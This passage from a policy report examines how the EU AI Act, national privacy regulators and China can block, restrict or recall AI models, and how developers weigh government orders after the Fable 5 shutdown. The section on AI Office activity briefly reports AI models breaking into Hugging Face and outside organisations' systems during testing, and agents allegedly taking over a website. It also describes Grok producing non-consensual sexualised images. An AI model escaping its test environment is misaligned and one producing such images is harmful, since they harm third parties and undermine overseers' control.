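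Anthropic's promises to the US government after the Fable 5 shutdown had a similar purpose. But the European procedure would have produced a formal decision, with a known legal effect if Anthropic broke its promises.

### Fines, hearings and appeals

The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaching its duties under the Act, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. In each case, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

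However, a developer could in theory pay a fine and keep its model on sale. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, gives the AI Office a more direct tool against some products. It mainly postpones rules on high-risk uses of AI and leaves Articles 91 to 93 and 101 unchanged, but it also puts the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, which would include apps like ChatGPT and Claude.ai. The AI Office can order the withdrawal or recall of such a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. Access to the model itself through an API still comes under Article 93.

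Developers have a right to be heard before the Commission requests a measure. Article 94 takes this right from a product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Under that law, the authority must state its exact grounds and give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

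Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and show the developer the evidence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Act has no special appeal against a recall, but a developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul the recall under the ordinary rules, and to suspend it in the meantime. The Commission might argue that a "request" is not a decision a court can review, but that would probably fail because the Commission can fine a company for refusing. Developers would therefore have a much clearer path to court in Europe than Anthropic had under US export law.

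### The urgent route

Under its procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that could end in a fine. This requires both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding (one that holds on a first look at the evidence) that the developer broke the Act. The rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

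This is the nearest European equivalent of the letter that shut down Fable 5, and its legal basis is open to challenge. The Commission wrote these rules under two clauses of the AI Act that call for detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Neither clause mentions interim measures. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the draft rules as procedural, with no new substantive obligations. A developer could argue that an immediate ban is more than procedure, and that only the EU's legislators could grant the power to impose one.

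The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 93 already covers withdrawal and that the older product law already allows urgent action before a hearing. But Article 93 only lets the Commission request a withdrawal, and an interim order goes further than a request.

### What a recall would do to a model

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it also takes it out of use for customers who already have it.

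Withdrawing a hosted model has nearly the same effect as recalling it, because customers have no copy to return. In both cases, the developer stops answering requests sent from the EU. A restriction could be milder, such as limiting the model to vetted security teams or turning off one feature.

A European recall would also be easier to carry out than the June order. It would apply to the EU market, so a developer could block customers by location and billing address without checking their nationality. Some people would get around the block by disguising their location, but the developer could comply without cutting off access outside the EU.

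A recall of an open-weight model could do little more than make the developer delete the file from its own download page and ask others to do the same. Article 93 is also addressed to the model's provider, normally its developer, and doesn't obviously reach a separate company that has downloaded the weights and rents out access to them.

### What the AI Office has done since August

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of them not already in informal contact with the office.

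OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention because OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. In September the Commission was also looking into a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). On September 11 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

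Both companies volunteered documents about the summer break-ins. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

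The Commission has publicly used only Article 91, with no known Article 93 measure or fine. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, but there is no sign that this is an Article 92 evaluation.

The investigations may also run into a legal problem because the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and lawyers have argued that it doesn't. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. That seems arguable if the developer later sold the same model, and weaker if it never did. A model already on sale, as Fable 5 was, would not raise this problem.

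The AI Office is small for the job. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. It also depends on others to learn about incidents. Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

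US political pressure may make the Commission even more cautious. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law this summer, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Recalling a leading US model would probably provoke at least as strong a reaction.

### How the procedure would have handled Fable 5

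The Commission did not yet have its powers in June. The timeline below assumes that it did, that Amazon reported its finding to the Commission on Thursday, June 11, and that the Commission contacted Anthropic the next day. Most of the times are estimates because the Act sets few time limits.

| Step | What would happen with Fable 5 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report (Article 55) | Possibly nothing, since a friendly researcher found the bypass and nobody was harmed | "Without undue delay" if a report is due |
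| Request for information (91) | The Commission asks for Amazon's report and Anthropic's own tests | About a week if officials hurry |
| Evaluation (92) | The AI Office consults the Board, gets access and tests the safeguards | Two to four weeks |
| Structured dialogue (93) | Anthropic offers a stricter classifier | Can run alongside the evaluation |
| Hearing (94) | Anthropic responds to the proposed measure | At least 10 working days |
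| Measure (93) | The Commission requests mitigation, a restriction or a recall | After the hearing |
| Fine (101) | Only if Anthropic broke the Act or refused to cooperate | Probably months |

At that pace, the Commission would have reached a decision in the second half of July. In practice it has been slower, and was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies more than seven weeks after news of the October requests.

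If the Commission had skipped the questions and tests and proposed a recall on June 12, the hearing period would still have run until June 26. The earliest working day for a decision was June 29. Fable 5 returned to sale on July 1 with its new classifier. The ordinary procedure would therefore have left the model online for the whole period in which the US government kept it offline.

Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous the bypass was. If Anthropic's tests were right and weaker models could do the same things, Europeans would have kept a useful product at little risk. The likely outcome would have been a binding commitment to install the classifier, with no shutdown. But if the bypass had allowed Mythos-level attacks, criminals would have had weeks to use it.

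For a threat like that, the Commission would need the urgent route, which has no minimum waiting time, so in principle it could act within a day. It would be harder to show that Anthropic had broken the Act. Given how much testing the company had done before launch, one bypass that revealed known flaws would be weak evidence of a breach. The Commission would have had a much stronger case if Amazon had instead shown Fable 5 writing new attacks on power stations.

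The ordinary written procedure is thus too slow for an emergency, but its urgent form is fast enough if the evidence is good. It is unclear whether a small office could assess such evidence in an evening, because nobody has tried. The office would at least have to put its exact grounds in writing, which Lutnick did not do in his letter.

### Delayed and withheld launches in Europe

European users have often waited longer than Americans for AI products, but laws other than the AI Act caused the best-known delays, which began before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on models.

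Privacy law has delayed or prevented several AI releases in the EU. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after Ireland's data protection regulator said the company had not given it enough information. Google launched Bard there a month later. In June 2024 Meta put off releasing its AI assistant in Europe when the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on people's Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta released a limited version in March 2025. It also withheld new Llama models that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Its main concern was reportedly privacy law.

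In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their products to rivals. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, against an AI product. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under the act after sexualised fake images made with the Grok chatbot spread on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

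The companies' explanations may be self-serving, because a firm lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for a delay. Still, in the Bard and Meta assistant cases, a regulator had raised a specific objection before the company delayed its launch. No comparable objection under Article 93 is publicly known, so these delays provide little evidence of how a recall power affects launches.

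## Countries that blocked chatbots until they were changed

The European Commission has not yet used its power to recall a model, but national regulators have blocked chatbots since 2023 under older laws on privacy and online content. They mostly wanted companies to handle personal data differently or to stop their chatbots from producing certain material. How far a company complied depended largely on whether it wanted to stay in the country.

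### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and acted ten days later.

It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) lets an authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so a ban on processing Italians' data was in effect a ban on the service. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds for the order:

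- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for training models on that data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's own terms did.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked Italian users itself. The Garante's board met OpenAI's managers by video on April 5. On April 11, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for the company. The Garante would suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by April 30. OpenAI's responses appear in the later decision to fine the company, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

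| Condition | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Explain how it uses personal data in training | Published a privacy policy that covers training |
| 2. Let people object to this use, even if they have never used ChatGPT | Gave Europeans a form for objections and deletion requests |
| 3. Let people correct false statements about them, or delete the data if correction is impossible | Accepted requests, but said it was still studying how to make corrections |
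| 4. Show the privacy notice before sign-up | Put links on the home, login and registration pages |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| 6. Let users keep their chats out of training | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Screen out minors by the age they declare | Barred under-13s, and admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed |
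| 8. Introduce real age checks by September 30 | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to check documents or estimate age from a selfie |
| 9. Run an information campaign, agreed with the Garante, in the Italian media | Placed newspaper advertisements and an interview without the Garante's agreement |

OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven conditions, and reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day, 29 days after the order. The Garante welcomed the changes. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the changes also applied to people outside Europe, so the Italian order affected the product in other countries too.

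The Garante accepted less than it had first asked for. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), which announced the conditions, required new users in Italy to declare that they were over 18, but OpenAI admitted teenagers who said that a parent had agreed. According to ThePrint, people who used the objection form had to supply detailed personal information and evidence, including relevant prompts, that OpenAI had processed their data.

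The third condition, on correcting false statements about people, was the only one that came close to requiring a change to the model itself. A language model has no separate entry for each person that a company can edit, as a database does. Its false statements come from patterns spread across billions of weights, and OpenAI did not know how to correct one reliably. The Garante had anticipated this by allowing deletion instead, and it let ChatGPT return with the problem unsolved.

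#### What became of the fine

The Garante was unhappy with the media campaign and kept investigating the original complaints after the service came back. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

A court in Rome annulled both penalties on March 18, 2026. The GDPR gives a company with a base in the EU one lead regulator for cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. But on February 15, 2024, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as the company's European base. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this, relying on a 2019 opinion from the EU's data protection board that an unfinished case moves to the new lead regulator. PPC Land's *Italian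 court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) notes that other European authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, and she accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the penalty case in January 2024. She was not asked to rule on the temporary ban of 2023.

The Garante got most of what it wanted within a month of the ban because OpenAI was losing Italian users every day the ban lasted. The fine took another 18 months and ultimately had no effect. Italy would find it harder to repeat the ban against a developer with an Irish base, although the GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

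The Italian case had no obvious effect on OpenAI's later launches. It may have made Google more careful with Bard, which the company held back from the EU that June, but nobody has shown this.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea, 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its chatbot app worldwide in January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. Italy and South Korea objected to how the app handled personal data, with very different results.

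#### Italy

On January 28, the Garante asked DeepSeek to explain its use of Italians' data. The company replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. In *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory".

Garante Privacy's order against DeepSeek on January 30, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), used the same article as the ChatGPT ban, but it imposed a "definitive" limit on data processing and listed no conditions for a return. The Garante found that DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English, had no representative in the EU, and stored data in China without the safeguards that EU law requires. It warned of criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

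The order had little visible effect. The app had already gone from the stores, and the website still worked for registered users when the Garante checked. DeepSeek had no office outside China, so Italian officials had little to threaten it with. It also gave its chatbot away and denied operating in Italy, whereas OpenAI had sold subscriptions there and offered within days to cooperate.

In April 2025 a second Italian regulator, the competition authority AGCM, opened a consumer-law case against DeepSeek for not clearly warning people about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. It got further than the first regulator, accepting binding commitments from the company that December and closing the case without finding an infringement. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that DeepSeek agreed to translate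 its terms into Italian, show a permanent Italian warning below the chat box, and add a further warning to answers on medical, legal or financial questions.

DeepSeek promised one Italian authority, AGCM, that it would improve a service that another, the Garante, had told it to stop providing to Italians. According to AGCM's decision, the web chat was accessible from Italy, but the app had been withdrawn from Italian stores. The Garante is not known to have lifted its order.

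#### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a milder approach, recommending that DeepSeek suspend its service while the commission examined it. DeepSeek agreed to stop new downloads. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that the app was removed from the local Apple and Google stores on the evening of Saturday, February 15. The website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025).

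The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including what they typed into the chatbot, which went to a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In April the commission recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for such transfers, delete the prompts it had already sent, publish a privacy policy in Korean, and check for and delete children's data. *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025) reports that the commission could open a formal investigation if DeepSeek refused. According to Asia Business Daily, a commission official said that if DeepSeek complied, it could decide for itself when to resume downloads.

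Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek published a Korean policy naming the four foreign companies that received data, and let users refuse the transfers and keep their chats out of training. DeepSeek had also added age checks and fixed several security flaws during the inspection, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). But when the app returned, the commission had not confirmed that the ByteDance subsidiary had deleted the old prompts.

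South Korea asked for less than Italy and told DeepSeek how it could return, which probably explains much of the difference. It also never had to settle whether its law applied to the company, because DeepSeek chose to cooperate. The weakness of this approach is that the commission lost its main leverage when downloads resumed, while the demand that was hardest to check was still unresolved.

### Grok and sexualised images, January 2026

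In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 under a 2020 regulation on online services, and Malaysia followed a day later under its communications law. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices, and objected that the companies, in their replies, relied mainly on users to report abuse. Both countries wanted safeguards that would stop Grok from making the images.

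Unlike Italy in 2023, the two countries could have Grok blocked on local networks without relying on the company. This made the blocks quick but incomplete. People could get round them with software that disguises their location, and Grok's account on X kept answering users in both countries.

The company had first restricted the feature on January 9, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics said this turned the abuse into a paid service. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after 12 days. Indonesia restored it on February 1, after 22 days, on condition that the company kept its promises.

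Western authorities opened investigations but left Grok online that month:

- In Britain, Ofcom began investigating X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. It can also ask a court to block a service in serious cases.
- In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a letter on January 16 demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. He cited state laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair business practices.
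- The European Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act on January 26.

After the new restrictions, Reuters found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing sexualised images in large numbers, but the chatbot still complied with most requests for them in private. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok to sexualise them, often saying that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kind of request.

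The reporters tested Grok from the United States and Britain, so their results do not show how it would respond to users in Malaysia. But Malaysia had restored access days before the second round of tests, and the results suggest officials should have tested the chatbot as well as looking at what appeared on X. The episode does not seem to have slowed xAI much. Grok 4.5 was available by July, and no regulator is known to have delayed it.

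### China's approval before launch

China checks chatbots before the public can use them. Under interim measures that took effect on August 15, 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This step is officially called "filing", but the regulator can withhold acceptance, so in practice the company needs approval.

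A technical standard from 2024 describes how companies should test their models. They need a bank of questions that a model should refuse, many of them political, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also answer at least 95% of a second set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which discourages companies from blocking everything. Companies should not use a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. A national standard with similar aims took effect in November 2025.

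The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025. Another 435 apps had gone through a lighter local registration for products built on a model already filed. Judging by these numbers, the system doesn't stop companies from launching chatbots, but it can delay them. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, when the first approvals came through. One developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process had taken months of guessing and adjusting.

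Foreign companies can wait longer for approval. Apple released Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 but had still not launched it in China at the end of 2025. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese regulator was holding up an application from Apple and its Chinese partner, Alibaba, because of the trade conflict with the United States. A company cannot resolve that kind of delay by improving its model.

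### Changes to the product and changes to the model

DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so people can run them without DeepSeek's app or website. Those who do so don't get the Korean privacy policy, the Italian warnings or the age checks, which are part of the app and website. They do get the effects of any training DeepSeek has done to reduce hallucinations, because those are in the weights. A practical way to tell whether a change was made to the model or only to the product is to check whether it remains when someone runs the weights elsewhere.

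By this test, OpenAI changed only its product to return to Italy. The opt-out forms may have changed the training data for later models, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been trained on the disputed data. At least some of Grok's limits were also outside the model, since they varied by country and a model's weights do not. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 was outside the model too.

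Regulators have good reasons to settle for changes to the product rather than the model. OpenAI could add a notice and an age gate in weeks, and an official could confirm they were there by opening the website. A product can also differ between countries, as with DeepSeek's Italian terms, which appear only to people with an Italian internet address. Training a separate model for Italy would cost far more, so a developer that agreed to change its model for one regulator would probably change it for everyone.

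AGCM, Italy's competition authority, asked for something closer to a change in the model. DeepSeek promised to invest in reducing hallucinations by filtering its training data more carefully, training the model further to discourage false answers, and letting it consult outside sources. The first two would alter the weights. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) acknowledges that current technology cannot prevent hallucinations entirely. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments and had to report on them, but as PPC Land points out, it did not have to show that its error rate had fallen. Most developers are trying to reduce hallucinations anyway, so it would be hard to tell whether the promise changed anything.

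China's rules have had a clearer effect on models, and that effect reaches other countries. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, or gave official answers, even when people ran it on their own computers. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer these questions. Changes made in training can therefore remain when a model is used outside the product they were made for, but when the weights are public, someone else can remove them with further training.

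The most drastic demand is to delete a model altogether. South Korea's privacy commission demanded this in a case involving the payments company Kakao Pay, on the grounds that customers' data had been unlawfully transferred to China, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. That model only calculated customer scores. Deleting a general-purpose model because of a fault in part of its training data would remove the basis of every product built on it, and neither Italy nor South Korea demanded that of OpenAI or DeepSeek.

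## How developers plan for the risk of an order

A company preparing to launch a frontier model in the United States has no published rules it can check to see whether the government will object. The review framework is unpublished, the June order against Anthropic set no written standard, and officials have since suggested that they might use export controls again. The company can either launch as soon as the model is ready and accept some risk of an order, or delay the launch for a government review that may reduce that risk.

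It is also unclear which officials the company has to convince. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a newsletter published six days after the June order, described a worsening clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over who should handle AI. Some of the White House's technical advisers were leaving. Howard Lutnick, whose standing in the administration had reportedly been poor, became a central figure within a week of signing the letter. One office's approval gives the company less assurance if another office can overrule it. In June, for example, OpenAI had briefed senior officials on GPT-5.6, but Lutnick still wanted more agencies to sign off.

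### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model will earn $10 million a day. A government review would delay the launch by 30 days and cost the developer $300 million in sales. If the developer skips the review and the government orders the model offline, the shutdown lasts 18 days, as Fable 5's did. The developer then loses $180 million in sales and another $500 million from customers who leave for good, for a total of $680 million.

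The review costs $300 million whatever happens. It saves $680 million only if it prevents an order that would otherwise have come. On average, then, the review pays for itself if

(chance of an order without review − chance of an order with review) × $680 million > $300 million.

Dividing 300 by 680 gives 0.44, so waiting makes financial sense only if the review cuts the chance of an order by at least about 44 percentage points. A cut from 60% to 10% would be enough. A developer that puts the original chance below 44%, say at 30%, has no financial reason to wait, because even cutting it to zero would not be enough.

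The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of review | Cost of an order | Cut in the chance of an order that justifies review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $300 million | $680 million | 44 points |
| A staged release keeps 40% of revenue during the review | $180 million | $680 million | 26 points |
| The review overlaps with 20 days of the developer's own testing | $100 million | $680 million | 15 points |
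| Customers use an older model at half the price during any wait | $150 million | $590 million | 25 points |
| The shutdown lasts 40 days | $300 million | $900 million | 33 points |
| No customers leave for good | $300 million | $180 million | No cut is large enough |

In the last row, a review would cost more than it saved even if it prevented an order that was otherwise certain, because a 30-day delay is longer than an 18-day shutdown. On these numbers, the case for review depends mostly on avoiding the permanent loss of customers.

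The 40-day shutdown comes from a real forecast. On June 18, six days into the Fable 5 shutdown, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the model would most likely return around July 22. Its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) also gave about a one-in-ten chance that the model would still be offline at the end of January 2027. A shutdown that long would cost the invented developer more than $2.8 billion, and a cut of just 11 points would then justify the review. A small risk of a very long shutdown can therefore matter more than how long a shutdown is most likely to last.

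### What the example leaves out

The overlap with internal testing is probably the most important correction. Developers spend the last weeks before a launch attacking their own safeguards, and officials can often examine the model at the same time. OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 probably overlapped with the government's. If the framework does limit employees' use of a model during a review, however, the two kinds of testing would interfere with each other and overlap less.

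A review might also do little to prevent an order. Anthropic gave officials access to Fable 5 before the launch, and the order still came three days after launch. Officials who examine a model closely may even object to something they would otherwise have missed. But skipping the review could provoke an order, which is roughly what Jeffrey Kessler and Emil Michael suggested in public. The developer has to guess how likely an order is with and without a review, based on very few cases.

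The example treats sales during a delay as lost, although some customers would buy later. But a frontier model doesn't stay at the frontier for long. Forkast reports that Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 12 weeks after it launched Fable 5. A 30-day delay would have taken up more than a third of that time.

New models may also earn less than the example assumes. Axios pointed out that AI companies usually subsidise their most powerful models at first, and that the June order in effect shortened Anthropic's subsidy for the most expensive model it had ever offered. Programmers who used Fable 5 through the API did pay full price. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* lists it at $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), twice the price of Opus 4.8. If a customer switched to Opus 4.8 and used it just as much,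 Anthropic would still have received half the revenue.

Finally, the calculation counts only the developer's money. If a review finds a dangerous flaw, the people the flaw would have harmed also benefit, but that benefit doesn't appear in the company's accounts unless someone would have sued.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share offering produced the fullest public account of how a developer sees these risks. A US company must file an S-1, which lists risk factors, before it first sells shares to the public. Reuters saw a draft prospectus at the start of October. Its report, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026), says Anthropic told investors that the government could again impose restrictions like those of June. The company warned of "significant reputational harm" among customers, employees and investors, regardless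 of how such a dispute ended.

The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing followed on October 26. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company listed the return of export controls and the White House's review framework as risks. Anthropic also warned that officials might apply rules to it selectively, treat it worse in contracts or in visa decisions for its staff, and take enforcement action that similar rivals would not face. This risk of unequal treatment differs from the one in the worked example, because a review can show that a model is safe enough but can't do much for a company that officials dislike.

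In connection with the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic warned more specifically that customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. About 94 pages of the company's roughly 300-page filing covered risks of all kinds. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that these included the risk that tighter rules in the US and other Western countries could help competitors elsewhere develop and grow faster.

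Risk factors are weak evidence of what a company expects. Lawyers write them broadly because investors may sue over a risk the company left out, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings are routine. The same report says government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company has much more to lose from an order that cuts off its commercial customers than from losing the government's business. Anthropic's warning about that risk is more informative than most because the June order actually happened.

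#### How much the order seems to have cost

FutureSearch updated its forecasts for Anthropic on June 18, after the order. Its central estimates barely changed, and it still expected a share sale in December and a stock market value of about $1.1 trillion 90 days later. But it saw a greater risk of a bad outcome. The 10th percentile of its forecast for the stock market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of a share sale before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. FutureSearch thought the main danger was that regulators would delay the sale by asking more questions about the new risk, and it worried less about customers losing interest.

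After Commerce lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised the pessimistic valuation to about $720 billion, recovering roughly three-quarters of the drop. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the June forecast. These figures are one forecaster's judgement and don't measure losses, but they are consistent with the order having made a bad outcome more likely without changing the most likely outcome.

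Anthropic's revenue also kept growing, reaching $16.8 billion from July to September, up 45% on the previous three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered this a slowdown by the company's standards. He attributed it to Fable's data-retention terms, disappointing Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and did not mention the order. He had no data on individual customers, so some may still have left because of the shutdown. A loss of $500 million, less than three days of revenue at that rate, would also be hard to see in a quarterly total.

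In the worked example, if few customers left, an 18-day shutdown may not cost enough to justify a 30-day wait. Developers have still cooperated with reviews, perhaps because they fear a longer shutdown or a second one, or want the testing for its own sake. They may also have found ways to make the delay cost less than 30 days of lost sales.

### Telling officials earlier

The large US developers now involve officials well before a launch. In June, Anthropic promised to give them earlier access, OpenAI put Astra through the voluntary review, and Google gave the government access to Gemini 4 Argon. The law firm HSF Kramer advises that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to skip the nominally voluntary review.

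The firm also suggests that negotiating may work better than suing, because Anthropic cooperated and got its models back within weeks. That is only one case, and no one knows how a court would have ruled on an urgent request from Anthropic. Still, the export controls lasted less than three weeks, while the Pentagon litigation was unresolved after nine months.

Fear may also keep companies from asking for clearer rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing a late-June Politico report, says industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls or something similar. One policy adviser who works with leading developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells a little bit". A trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, did speak up, which is easier for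 an association than for a company about to launch a model. Its policy head, Paul Lekas, called for a formal process to replace one-off decisions.

### Wider safety margins and nationality checks

A developer can also reduce the risk of an order by making its filters stricter. Stricter filters take much less time than a 30-day delay, and the developer can reverse them. The clearest example is the classifier that Anthropic added in June, since officials were holding up the model while the company built it. The stricter filters on GPT-5.6 Sol may be another example.

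Caution about the government can't explain every wide margin, though. Anthropic gave Fable 5 unusually strict safeguards at launch, before any order, and loosened the biology filters in August, after the dispute was over. A developer thinking only about officials would have had little reason to loosen anything so soon. A wide margin also blocks more requests, and a developer that blocks too many will lose users to rivals.

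Nationality checks could let a developer block foreign users without shutting out everyone, as Anthropic had to do in June because it could not tell which users were foreign. Anthropic's new privacy policy allows it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. The change does not appear to have been a response to the order, although HSF Kramer presumed it was. PPC Land reports that Anthropic published the policy on June 8, four days before the letter arrived, and that it applies only to consumer accounts. Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, called the identity checks "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The company could have been preparing for trouble with the government, since officials were already uneasy about foreign access to Mythos, but there is no public evidence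 that it was.

No leading developer is publicly known to have built a system that could cut off foreigners while still serving Americans. Such a system would have to cover business customers, who were the hardest to check in June. It would also make the next order easier to issue. Much of the pressure on the government to settle the Fable 5 dispute came from Americans who had lost access, and an order that did not affect them would provoke fewer complaints in Washington.

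### Customers' fallback plans

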